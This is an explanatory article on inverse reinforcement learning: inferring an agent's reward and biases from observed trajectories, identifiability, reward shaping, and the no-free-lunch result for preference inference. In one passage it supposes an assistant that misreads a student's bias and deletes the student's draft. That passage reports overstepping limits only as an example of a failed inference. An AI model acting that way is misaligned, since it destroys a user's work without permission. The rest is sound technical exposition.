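# Inferring an Agent's Reward and Biases from Several Observed Trajectories

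## Rewards, planners and trajectories

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from records of what it does. Cognitive scientists call much the same thing inverse planning. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine. The observer, who can be a person or an algorithm, looks for a reward function, which gives each situation and action a number for how much the agent values it. People's choices are an imperfect guide to what they want, because people often procrastinate, misjudge odds and act on stale information. Much of this follows a pattern, so the observer has to use the same evidence to infer both the reward and the systematic ways in which the agent fails to maximize it.

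### The decision problem

The agent's situation is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. In a test case adapted from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), a woman walks through a town to find lunch. The states are the street corners. The actions are the moves she can make at each corner, plus sitting down to eat where there is a restaurant. The transition function T(s′|s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on her current corner and move, not on how she got there. The reward function r(s, a) might give 10 for eating at a vegetarian café, 6 for eating at a doughnut shop and 0 for everything else. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of a reward one step later.

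A policy π(a|s) is the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one recorded walk, a sequence of states and actions from the first corner to the meal. The value of a policy from a given corner is the total reward she can expect by following it, with later rewards discounted:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Suppose the doughnut shop is three blocks along the shortest route to the café, and the café is two blocks further on. With γ = 0.9, at the start of the walk the café is worth 0.9⁵ × 10 ≈ 5.9 and the doughnuts are worth 0.9³ × 6 ≈ 4.4. One block before the doughnut shop, the values are 7.3 for the café and 5.4 for the doughnuts. Both have grown by the same factor, so their order cannot change on the way, and a walker who maximises value goes past the shop and eats at the café.

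### The planner, and three ways to miss lunch

Suppose the record shows her heading for the café and stopping for doughnuts. To explain this, we need one more object, the planner, which turns a reward function and a description of the environment into a policy. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) writes the planner as a function D, so that the policy is π = D(w, r), where r is the reward function and w is the environment without its rewards. One planner maximises reward exactly. Another, the Boltzmann-rational planner, picks better actions more often than worse ones. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) holds the environment fixed and treats the planner as a map from rewards to policies that contains all of the agent's rationality and irrationality.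 Including w is more useful when the same agent is observed in different environments, because her policy can change while her planner stays the same.

Her stop for doughnuts could be random error: she meant to walk on, and on another day she would have.

A bias could also explain why she eats the doughnuts. Her planner might weight a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + d) instead of γ to the power d. At the start, the café then scores 10/6, about 1.7, and the doughnuts 1.5, so she sets off for the café. One block from the doughnut shop, the café scores 2.5 and the doughnuts 3, so she stops for doughnuts, even though she has the same reward function as the woman who walked past.

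Or she may falsely believe that the café is closed because a passer-by told her so. A perfect planner with that belief would also stop for doughnuts.

Over many walks, these causes tend to produce different patterns. Random errors vary from walk to walk. The bias makes her stop at the same door each time, and has no effect on routes that avoid the door. The false belief lasts until she learns the truth. An observer could treat the false belief as part of the planner, which would then plan from a wrong map, but Evans and colleagues represent it separately as a probability distribution over states, which the agent updates as she sees more. This separation is useful because telling her that the café is open corrects the false belief but doesn't reduce the temptation. The distinction between false beliefs and biases isn't always sharp, though. One of the artificial agents that Shah and colleagues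 built is overconfident. It overestimates the probability of the likeliest result of each move, and so takes short paths close to danger. They class this as a bias, although it is also a false belief about T that the agent never corrects.

Economists often explain the scatter in people's choices differently. They assume that the agent responds optimally to something the observer does not see, such as rain or a friend in the window. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, shows that under standard assumptions this account and the machine-learning account of noisy choice give the same formula for the probability of each action. An observer therefore cannot tell from the choice data whether the walker made a mistake or responded to something unseen.

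The word "bias" covers several formally different things. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead uses a truncated version of the procedure that predicts consequences. Weakness of will looks more like a change in the weights on the agent's preferences, with near ones gaining on distant ones. A prejudice ranks some things above others, just as a preference does, and counts as a bias only because its holder disowns it. When a recommender system draws someone towards more and more extreme videos, the person's preferences themselves change. An observer could in principle write all of these into a planner, since a planner can be almost any map, but in practice the observer picks a model with a few adjustable parameters. A model whose only bias parameter is impatience cannot represent the prejudice, so fitting it will attribute the prejudice's effects to the reward or to noise.

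### The smoker who wishes to quit

Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to stop. An observer with a few months of records can predict almost perfectly whether this person will smoke tomorrow, but cannot tell whether the person values smoking above health, or values health above smoking and has a planner that gives today's craving too much weight. Both explanations produce the same policy, so another year of the same records would not help the observer distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if the planner can be anything, every possible reward function is compatible with the observed policy.

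Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, changed the standard "rational addiction" model, in which smokers weigh the later consequences of the habit consistently, by giving smokers preferences that are inconsistent over time. The new model kept the predictions about forward-looking behaviour that they and others had tested, but it implied a different tax policy. They estimated that the best cigarette tax was at least one dollar a pack higher than under rational addiction, because the tax should also account for the harm that smokers do to themselves.

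A different kind of evidence favours the inconsistent model. Gruber and Köszegi point out that smokers fail to see how hard quitting will be and look for devices to control themselves. A smoker with consistent preferences has little use for such a device. This evidence comes from observing the same person facing a different choice, and observing more days of smoking would not have supplied it.

### What "several trajectories" can mean

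An observer with several trajectories may have any of three rather different collections of data.

The simplest set of trajectories consists of repeats in one situation. Suppose the woman walks from the same corner past the same restaurants on twenty days. If she stops for doughnuts on eighteen of them, the stops are probably not slips. With more repeats, the observer can estimate her policy more precisely, but only her policy, and only at the corners she visits. Once the observer knows that policy, another repeat adds no information, as was the case for the observer with the smoker's diary.

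An observer can learn more by watching one agent in varied situations, such as when the starting point moves, a road closes or a new shop opens. If she reaches the café whenever her route avoids the doughnut shop, that is evidence against the idea that she simply prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed their model one agent in three different episodes, in which the agent ate at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once. Counting visits would favour the doughnuts without accounting for what the agent had to walk past. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that, when the observer already knows how the agent plans, two environments with sufficiently different transitions determine the reward up to a constant. When the planner is unknown, the inference depends on it staying the same across situations. Shah and colleagues make that assumption openly and call it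 a strong one. Their formulation also lets the reward change from task to task, so that only the planner carries over. People probably plan alike in variants of a single task, but they may bring different rules of thumb, and so different biases, to different tasks.

Third, the trajectories may come from several agents, and the observer must then decide what the agents share. If everyone in town wants the same lunch and they differ only in how far ahead they look, their routes carry information about foresight as well as taste. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that both the reward and the discount factor can be identified from the behavior of agents with different planning horizons. If instead half the town loves the café and half loves doughnuts, an observer who treats all the walks as one person's will see one indecisive person and attribute the differences between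 people to random error.

### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

An observer who only wants to reproduce what the agent does does not need to infer a reward or a planner. Imitation learning fits a policy directly to recorded pairs of states and actions, without assuming that the actions serve a goal. The policy works well enough until the environment changes. If the street to the café closes, the recorded walks contain no detour, but an observer who knows that the woman values the café can plan one.

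Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 demonstration by Fu, Luo and Levine in which a four-legged artificial "ant" that had learned by imitation failed completely once two of its legs were disabled. With a reward function inferred by Fu, Luo and Levine's method, the ant developed a new crawling gait. The method's guarantee required predictable transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. In 2026 Lee, Sudhir and Wang adapted the method to readers of serial fiction, whose rewards do depend on their actions, by fixing the reward for quitting the story at zero.

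Economists want the reward for much the same reason, to forecast the effect of policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that nobody can tell from past data what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, estimated what Danish car owners value and then computed the market under other tax rates. They estimated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A model that only copied owners' behaviour could not support the claim about who is better off. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 system for Google Maps, which inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24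 per cent.

To predict where the woman will eat in a new town, the observer needs to know both her reward and her bias. To help her, the observer needs to separate the reward from the bias, or it will send her past more doughnut shops. Shah and colleagues give an example of this kind of mistake. A graduate student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after some sleepless nights. An observer who attributes this to impatience may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

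### Origins

The idea developed in at least three fields. In econometrics, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) is the founding case. It studies Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher either kept or replaced each bus's engine. The state was the mileage since the last replacement. The reward was the negative of the cost, including the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down, which no ledger records. Rust used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses to estimate the costs under which Zurcher's decisions would be optimal, and called this solving the "inverse" problem.

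Replacing an engine cost about $9,500 on the newer buses and $7,500 on those from 1975, yet Zurcher replaced the newer engines 57,600 miles sooner on average. Rust inferred that the newer buses' running costs presumably rose faster. That follows if Zurcher was trying to keep costs down, but if he was just overly careful with new buses, the same figures would be evidence of a bias. Rust defended his reading by noting that Zurcher had more than twenty years of experience and good reason to do the job well. This is sensible, but it is an assumption about the planner that did not come from the mileage records.

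*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) brought to machine learning the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented three algorithms, two that require the agent's entire policy and one that works from a finite set of trajectories. Many reward functions make the same policy optimal, so the algorithms use a heuristic to choose the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin.

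Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, asked whether people reason this way about one another. Their subjects watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged each figure's goal, either during the movement or afterwards. In a third experiment, they predicted the figure's next actions. The model gives each move a penalty proportional to its length, gives standing still the same penalty as a straight step, and ends the penalties once the figure reaches its goal. Bayes' rule then turns the probability of the moves given a goal into the probability of a goal given the moves. The experiments supported the view that people judge goals by an approximately rational inference of this kind. However, the figures could see the whole maze, so the model did not allow for false beliefs, and it did not include biases either. Rust had assumed that the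 agent optimises, as had Ng and Russell. Baker and colleagues relaxed this assumption only by letting the agent sometimes fail to choose the best action.

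## Inferring the reward of a nearly rational agent

Baker and colleagues assume that their agent sometimes makes mistakes. Given a rule for how the probability of a mistake depends on how much reward it loses, an observer can calculate how strongly each recorded action supports one possible reward over another. This is the standard method of inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the planner, discount factor and transition probabilities as known and infers only the reward.

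### From a reward to choice probabilities

Suppose the woman looking for lunch has reached the door of the doughnut shop. Doughnuts are worth 6 to her now. The café is two blocks away, so with γ = 0.9 its 10 points are worth 8.1. A Boltzmann-rational planner takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its long-run value), where the rationality parameter β sets how reliably the planner chooses the better action. The odds that she walks on are therefore exp(2.1β) to 1. She walks on 55 per cent of the time with β = 0.1, 89 per cent with β = 1, and almost always with β = 10.

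At the door she has only one choice left. Earlier in the walk, the value of a move depends on choices she has yet to make, and those will be noisy too. The soft Bellman equation handles this by defining two values in terms of each other:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′), summing over the next states s′

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)), summing over the actions a.

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and carrying on from there, and V(s) is the value of being in s. The probability of each action is then

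π(a|s) = exp(β [Q(s, a) − V(s)]).

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum. V(s) exceeds the largest Q(s, a) by at most log(number of actions)/β, so as β grows, the equation approaches the ordinary one for a perfect planner. To solve it, the observer guesses V, computes Q, recomputes V from Q, and repeats. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the procedure converges to the only solution.

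### Slips or unseen reasons

At the door, with β = 1, the equation gives V = log(e^6 + e^8.1) ≈ 8.22. That is more than the 8.1 she would get by always walking on, even though her mistakes should lower the value. If 11 per cent of her visits end in doughnuts by mistake, her expected reward at the door is only 0.89 × 8.1 + 0.11 × 6 ≈ 7.87. The difference of about a third of a point is the entropy of her choice, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Machine-learning papers usually add this entropy to the agent's objective as a bonus, as if she preferred to vary her choices.

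Economists get the same third of a point from influences that only the agent sees, such as the rain or the friend in the window. They represent these influences by adding a random amount to each action's reward, and the agent always takes the action with the largest total. The amounts follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail) with scale 1/β. On this reading the extra value is real, because she gains by choosing after she has seen the influences. Kang proves that the two accounts agree on Q as well as on the policy. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy, but that is an argument from plausibility.

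The difference between the two readings matters most to someone who wants to help her. If the stops are slips, each one loses her 2.1 points, and an assistant should steer her past the shop. But if she had a good reason to stop on those days, steering her past it does harm.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), whose Bayesian method Rawat and Rust describe, modelled an agent that can slip at any step but values later states as though it would never slip again. This agent assigns the door a value of 8.1, while one that foresaw its own slips would assign it 7.87. These differences are small and vanish as β grows, but "nearly rational" can describe several planners, and the observer has to choose one.

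The economists' account also assumes that the unseen influences are independent from one step to the next. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say that researchers make it to keep the computation manageable. It affects how much an observer can learn from repeated observations. If a friend of hers works at the doughnut shop for a month, twenty stops that month share one cause. An observer who counts them as twenty independent pieces of evidence will be far too sure that she loves doughnuts.

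### Adding up several trajectories

Given the assumption, the probability of a whole set of trajectories is a product over every step of every one:

P(data | r) = Π π(a|s) T(s′|s, a), over all recorded steps (s, a, s′).

The transition factors do not depend on the reward, so they cancel when the observer compares one reward function with another. Taking logarithms leaves

log P(data | r) = Σ n(s, a) log π(a|s) + a constant,

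where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s. For an agent with a fixed policy, then, the observer needs only a tally. It makes no difference where one walk ended and the next began, or in what order they came.

In the Bayesian version, the observer starts with a prior probability for each reward function and multiplies it by this likelihood. Suppose the observer considers only two hypotheses about a repeated choice between A and B, the first that A is better by 1 and the second that A is worse by 1. With β = 1, the probability of choosing A is 0.731 under the first hypothesis and 0.269 under the second. Each choice of A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by e, about 2.72, and each choice of B divides them by e. Three choices of A in a row take even odds to e³, about 20 to 1. With β = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.525 and 0.475, so each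 choice of A multiplies the odds by only 1.105, and three in a row take even odds to about 1.35 to 1.

With β = 0.1, the observer needs to see thirty more choices of A than of B to reach odds of 20 to 1. Such an agent chooses A only slightly more often than B, so a lead of thirty takes about 600 choices on average. With β = 1, the observer needs a lead of only three, which takes six or seven choices on average.

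Real problems have far more than two candidate rewards. Ramachandran and Amir explored them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of reward functions that spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Rawat and Rust report that Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's earlier rule of choosing the largest margin amounts to picking the most probable reward under an implicit prior that favours rewards near zero.

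Maximum likelihood uses no prior and finds the single reward that makes the data most probable. The observer usually writes the reward as a weighted sum of features of each step, such as its length, its steepness or the traffic. For each trial set of weights, the observer solves the soft Bellman equation, calculates how much of each feature an agent with those weights would collect on average, and compares this with the recorded trajectories. If the recorded walkers climb 40 metres a trip and the model's walkers climb 60, the observer lowers the weight on climbing. The search stops when the averages match. Econometricians call this the nested fixed point algorithm, since every trial involves solving a planning problem. Hotz and Miller found a faster method in 1993. It estimates the choice probabilities directly from the tally of observed choices and then solves a few linear systems once,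 but noise in the tally carries over into the estimated reward.

Ziebart and colleagues arrived at the same procedure between 2008 and 2010 from a different starting point, and called it maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Many policies match the feature averages in the recorded trajectories. They proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, because it assumes nothing beyond the data. This is the Boltzmann policy, with the feature weights as its reward. The 2008 version measured the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes randomness in the environment as well as the agent's own variation. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives a case where this goes wrong. Suppose every action sends the agent to a random state, and one state has a higher reward than the rest. The 2008 formula predicts more frequent visits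 to that state, although the agent can do nothing to cause them. The 2010 version avoids this error by measuring only the entropy of the agent's choices.

Rawat and Rust present the entropy and likelihood methods as equivalent. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show that the two agree when the data are unlimited, and that with finite data they agree if every action has a certain outcome. If outcomes are partly random, chance variation in finite data makes the two estimates differ. The entropy problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not the best solution, but the likelihood problem is not convex in general. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the entropy method's squared error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of trajectories.

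Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes held back for testing. Barnes and colleagues applied the same idea on a far larger scale in Google Maps. Rawat and Rust report that the system's reward function has 360 million parameters, more than three for each recorded trip, and describes how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The system's gain in route quality shows that the inferred reward is good for recommending routes, but it is weaker evidence that travellers actually have that reward, since many other reward functions would recommend the same routes.

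### The scale of the reward

Part of the ambiguity is visible in the choice between A and B. Dividing one Boltzmann probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

log [π(A)/π(B)] = β (Q(A) − Q(B)).

The frequencies on the left determine only the product on the right, β times the difference in reward. An agent that picks A 73 per cent of the time may have β = 1 and value A more than the alternative by 1, or have β = 0.1 and value it more by 10. In the worked example, the observer could tell whether the evidence was worth three choices or a third of one only because it was given β.

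The observer cannot determine β and the scale of the reward separately, even with more data or observations from different environments. If every reward is multiplied by a positive number c and β is divided by c, then Q and V are also multiplied by c, so βQ, βV and the policy do not change. This holds for any transitions and discount factor. Most studies therefore set β = 1 and measure reward in units of the agent's own noise. This preserves the order of the agent's preferences and the ratios between rewards, such as how many minutes of traffic a scenic road is worth.

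An observer cannot compare the strength of two agents' preferences from their choices alone. If one person picks the café 95 per cent of the time and another picks it 60 per cent of the time, the second may care less about lunch or may be more careless. To distinguish these explanations, the observer needs a reward difference known from elsewhere, such as a price difference between two otherwise identical meals, and can then estimate β from the choice frequencies. For a single Boltzmann-rational agent, assuming the wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, but it causes more serious errors when other features of the planner are also uncertain.

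### What unlimited data leave open

Suppose β is known and the observer can watch the agent forever. A Boltzmann-rational agent has some chance of taking any available action. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that if such an agent can also get from any state to any other, one endless trajectory reveals its whole policy. Knowing the whole policy still leaves the reward uncertain.

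Consider a driver who gains a point for every metre climbed and loses a point for every metre descended. If the driver does not discount, these points cannot affect the choice of route, because every route between two addresses has the same net climb. No number of trips would reveal whether the driver has this taste for altitude. With discounting, the general form of such an invisible change is called potential shaping. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

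r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s).

Then r and r′ produce exactly the same policy. To prove it, let Q and V solve the soft Bellman equation for r, and try Q′ = Q − Φ and V′ = V − Φ as the solution for r′. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, it comes out of the smoothed maximum:

(1/β) log Σ exp(β [Q(s, a) − Φ(s)]) = V(s) − Φ(s) = V′(s).

In the other half of the equation, the two terms containing Φ(s′) cancel:

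r′(s, a) + γ E[V′(s′)] = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − Φ(s) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = Q′(s, a).

So Q′ and V′ are the unique solution to the equation for r′. The policy depends only on Q′ − V′, which equals Q − V. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping does not change a perfect planner's choices.

For a Boltzmann-rational agent in a single environment, shaping is the whole of the remaining ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show this by solving the policy formula for the reward:

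r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a].

Replacing V with any function of the state gives a reward that produces the observed policy. The feasible reward set, meaning all rewards consistent with the behaviour, thus has one member for each possible value function, and any two members differ by a shaping term. For example, a town with 100 corners and four moves at each has 400 unknown rewards. The four probabilities at a corner sum to one, so the policy provides only 300 independent numbers, which leaves one number per corner undetermined. Bayesian inference does not resolve this ambiguity, because all members of the set have the same likelihood and their relative probabilities therefore remain the same as in the prior.

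A perfect planner's behavior narrows down the reward even less. The planner takes one best action in each state, so the observer learns that this action is at least as good as the others, but not how much better it is. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes the feasible set in this case with linear inequalities. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since every action is equally good under that reward. Occasional Boltzmann errors therefore help the observer, because their frequency shows how much better one action is than another.

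The ambiguity does no harm if the observer only wants to predict what the woman will do in the same town, but it can if the town changes. Let the corner between the doughnut shop and the café have Φ = −5, and let every other place have Φ = 0. The shaped reward subtracts 4.5 when she walks on from the shop and adds 5 when she leaves the next corner. Discounted to the shop door, the 5 is worth 4.5 and cancels the subtraction. She therefore behaves just as before, and no record of her behaviour in this town could distinguish the two rewards. Now suppose the town builds a footbridge that takes her straight from the shop to the café. Under the original reward, walking on is worth 9 against 6 for the doughnuts, and with β = 1 she walks on 95 per cent of the time. Under the shaped reward, she still loses 4.5 by walking on but no longer passes the corner where she would gain it back. Walking on is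 then worth 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, and she does so 18 per cent of the time.

### Filling the gap by convention

Econometricians usually fill the gap by assumption. In each state they choose one action, the anchor, and declare its reward known, most often zero. Kang proves a result of Magnac and Thesmar (2002) that this is enough to determine every other reward. The argument computes the value of the anchor action twice. By the policy formula it is V(s) + (1/β) log π(anchor|s). By the soft Bellman equation, with an anchor reward of zero, it is γ E[V(s′) | s, anchor]. Setting the two equal gives

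V(s) = γ E[V(s′) | s, anchor] − (1/β) log π(anchor|s),

an equation in V alone with exactly one solution, and V together with the policy determines the reward.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and says that it does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Which description is right depends on how the reward is used. The anchor is harmless in the town where the observer collected the data, because any policy of this kind fits some reward with the chosen anchor. In a changed town, the anchor is a factual claim about the woman's reward, and predictions can be wrong if it is false. Suppose the observer fixes the reward of walking on at zero, but the woman dislikes the block after the doughnut shop and enjoys leaving the next corner, as in the shaped reward. The model will fit all her past walks perfectly but predict that she uses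 the footbridge 95 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 18 per cent.

### Observing the agent in other environments

A better remedy is to watch what she does after the footbridge opens. Amin and Singh studied an observer who can choose the environments, as a psychologist chooses the mazes for a mouse. For a perfect planner with rewards attached to states, they divide the ambiguity into two parts. No experiment can remove the first part, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no choice in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the observer can impose any transitions, a small, logarithmic number of well-chosen environments removes the second part completely. If the observer must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking whichever adds the most information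 at each step comes close to the best possible sequence.

The proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments can be enough applies to Boltzmann-rational agents, and the observer need not have chosen the environments. Suppose the observer knows the policies π₁ and π₂ of agents with the same reward, one with transitions T₁ and discount factor γ₁, the other with T₂ and γ₂. The formula for the reward must give the same answer in both, so for every state and action

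[V₁(s) − γ₁ E₁V₁(s′)] − [V₂(s) − γ₂ E₂V₂(s′)] = (1/β) log [π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)].

The left-hand side contains two unknown value functions, each with one number per state, and the right-hand side is data. These equations form a linear system, and the reward is identifiable if enough of them are independent.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that an observer can run before collecting any data. Write |S| for the number of states, I for the identity matrix, and T₁(a) for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a in the first environment. Place the matrices I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side, and stack these pairs for all actions. The observer can recover the reward up to an added constant if and only if

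rank of the stacked matrix = 2|S| − 1.

The rank is the number of independent equations in the 2|S| unknowns. One unknown always remains free because adding a constant to the reward has no observable effect.

If only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler. The observer subtracts each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacks the differences. The resulting matrix must have rank |S| − 1, which means that the agent's actions have to lead to sufficiently different places. Where every action sends the agent to a random state, as in the example from Kim and colleagues, all the differences between transition matrices are zero, and differences in the discount factor reveal nothing about the reward. Rolland and colleagues note that the same condition determines whether observing one agent is enough when the observer may assume that the reward depends only on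 the state.

In 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 every time. On a grid of 100 squares, they recovered the reward from two agents whose moves went wrong at different rates, and also from two agents with different discount factors. A single agent whose environment changes can replace the two agents, provided that its reward stays the same and it has had time to adapt.

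Transition probabilities are usually estimated, and a small error can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. If the estimated system is far enough from losing an independent equation, relative to the error in the transitions, the true system also passes the test. If the system only just passes, small errors in the estimated policies will probably cause large errors in the inferred reward.

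In some environments, the observer cannot identify the reward however many agents they watch. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any state that includes something the agent cannot influence, such as the weather or the stock market. If the woman enjoys sunshine, for example, she gets the same enjoyment on every route, so it never affects her choice. The proof covers most applications in economics, but failing to identify the reward for this reason is often harmless, because the observer usually needs only to predict behaviour correctly in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that watching the agent in two environments guarantees a correct prediction in a third exactly when watching it in the third would not narrow the feasible set further. On a 400-state grid where a random wind pushed the agents about, the reward was never identifiable, yet watching agents under four wind patterns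 was enough to predict behaviour under any other.

They found the same in a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The rank was 552, but identification required 799. The condition for transfer still held for a third environment in which productivity fluctuated much more. When they also assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), this added the missing equations, and the data determined the reward completely.

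A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. As the deadline approaches, the agent's policy changes but its reward does not, so the observer can compare early choices with late ones. Kim and colleagues analysed this for deterministic environments. In these, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so for any two trajectories from the same starting point, the observer can use their frequencies to calculate the difference in total reward. Whether the totals determine the reward of each step again depends on the rank of a matrix, in this case one that counts how often each possible trajectory includes each step.

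The table may not determine the reward even when the agent visits every corner. If the street corners can be coloured black and white so that every move changes colour, then adding c to the reward at black corners and subtracting c/γ at white ones changes the total for every trajectory from a given corner by the same amount, and so changes no choice. The pattern breaks if the woman can wait a turn at even one corner. Cao and colleagues, who extended the analysis to uncertain outcomes, show that if she can wait at her starting corner and reach every other corner within d moves, any deadline at least d + 1 moves away is enough to identify the reward. The observer must also know what the final state is worth to her, and needs many trajectories because the policy must be tallied separately for each remaining time. Under these conditions, repeated walks in one town make the reward identifiable,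 though they add nothing once the policy of an agent without a deadline is known.

All of these results require a fixed reward. If the reward can change at every step, each step has its own unknown value function and the feasible set grows. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, narrow this set by assuming that the reward changes rarely. Their algorithm works backwards from the final step, extends each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the policy, and starts a new interval when none can. They prove that it finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. They also look for rewards built from as few features as possible, without being given the features, but this problem is harder and they solve it only approximately. Rare changes and few features are assumptions about the agent, just as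 an anchor action is. If several rewards achieve the smallest number of changes, the algorithm picks one of them. If the agent's reward actually drifts a little every day, the algorithm will infer occasional, abrupt changes instead.

The identification results for different discount factors also assume that the observer knows those factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies an observer who must infer them along with a shared reward. In its designed test environments, a search over discount factors in steps of 0.01 found a reward that reproduced the agents' policies only at the true values. In a toy environment with only two agents, however, every assumed pair of discount factors had a reward that reproduced both policies. For each pair, this reward was unique up to a constant but not necessarily the true one, so an observer who didn't know the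 discount factors could fit all the behaviour perfectly and still infer the wrong reward. About 40 per cent of these rewards transferred poorly to new tasks.

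## Why behaviour alone cannot separate reward from bias

An observer who knows how an agent plans can remove most of the ambiguity about its reward by watching it in a second environment. But an observer trying to tell whether the woman stops for doughnuts because she is impatient or because she prefers them does not know how she plans. Armstrong and Mindermann study this case, in which the observer must infer both the planner and the reward and assumes nothing about either. They give the observer the agent's complete policy, which removes sampling error, so watching more walks would add no information.

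### Four explanations of one lunch

At the first corner, the woman can set off for the café or go home, and she sets off. At the door of the doughnut shop, she can walk on or stop, and she stops. These two choices make up her policy π. An explanation of π pairs a planner p with a reward function R, and the pair is compatible with π if p(R) = π. Most people would accept the pair in the first row of the table below. Armstrong and Mindermann construct the other three, which they call degenerate.

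| Planner | Reward | What an assistant maximising this reward would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divides a reward d steps away by 1 + d | Café 10, doughnuts 6 | Get her past the shop to the café |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for every action she in fact takes, 0 for any other | Have her repeat the same walk |
| Ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
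| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for every action she in fact takes, 0 for any other | Stop her from doing what she does |

In the second row, stopping at the door scores 1 and walking on scores 0, so a perfect maximiser stops. In the third row, she stops by reflex and nothing matters to her. In the fourth row, stopping scores −1, so a perfect minimiser stops. All four pairs predict both of her choices correctly.

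The planner that ignores its reward produces the same policy when any other reward replaces zero. So for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. This is the no-free-lunch theorem for inferring preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its proof trivial.

Any sensible pair of planner p and reward R also has a degenerate counterpart that produces the same policy π. Define −p as the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. If the woman hates the café at −10 and the doughnuts at −6, and she impatiently seeks out whatever is worst for her, she takes the same walk. An assistant that accepted this explanation would keep her away from both restaurants.

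In Bayesian terms, the observer needs the probability of the policy given a reward, which is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summing over all planners p.

An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β puts all the probability on one planner, so the sum has only one term. Without some distribution P(p) over planners, the observer cannot compute the likelihood and so cannot apply Bayes' rule.

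### Unlimited data

The woman's choices after a new footbridge opens rule out many rewards if the observer knows her planner, but none if the planner could be any function. One such function outputs the old walk for the old town and the new walk for the new town, whatever the reward is. Assuming that her planner never changes does not exclude this function, since it is the same in both towns.

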